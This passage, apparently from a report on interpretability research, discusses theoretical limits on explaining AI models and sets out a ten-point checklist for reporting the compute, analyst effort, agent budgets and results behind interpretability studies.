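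Theory can set some limits that no tool will overcome, but so far it doesn't provide estimates of the analyst effort or computation required. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that four things cannot all be true: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so it applies to any method. However, it covers only perfect faithfulness and ignores computation time, so it can't be used to estimate how much more effort or computation is needed to go from 80% to 90% faithfulness on a larger model.

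Other theorists do study computing time. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when people can efficiently obtain explanations for combinations of several models. Such results describe how the worst-case time grows over a class of models. They cannot give the time needed to explain a particular network, which may be much easier than the worst case, so researchers still have to measure what their existing methods require.

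### What to report

A report that includes the following would let readers apply any of the four rules:

1. The subject model's total parameters, parameters used per token, layers, width and pretraining compute, and whether the developer used distillation. If the developer has not published these, give a range and explain the estimate.
2. The behaviours or features studied, how the researchers chose them, and the target score they set in advance. Include the score for a suitable baseline, such as a randomized copy of the model.
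3. Compute in FLOPs and GPU-hours, with the type of hardware, split into collecting activations, training dictionaries, labelling, tracing and testing. State whether the FLOPs include inactive features.
4. Analyst hours for the same stages, the number of analysts and their experience. List the time spent building software and writing instructions for agents separately.
5. For AI explainers and agents, the model version, date, tokens and price, and both the budget allowed and the budget used.
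6. Every training run and every prompt attempted, including failures. For each abandoned prompt, give the time spent and the reason for stopping.
7. The full cost of each reusable part, including those made by others, and the additional cost of one more prompt.
8. Scores for each model at three or more levels of spending, ideally spanning a factor of 100, with confidence intervals, dictionary sizes and L0. Record the effort spent searching for explanations separately from the effort spent checking them.
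9. Results from the same version of the method on every model compared, and on at least one public reference model.
10. A mark on every figure that is an estimate, a lower bound or missing.
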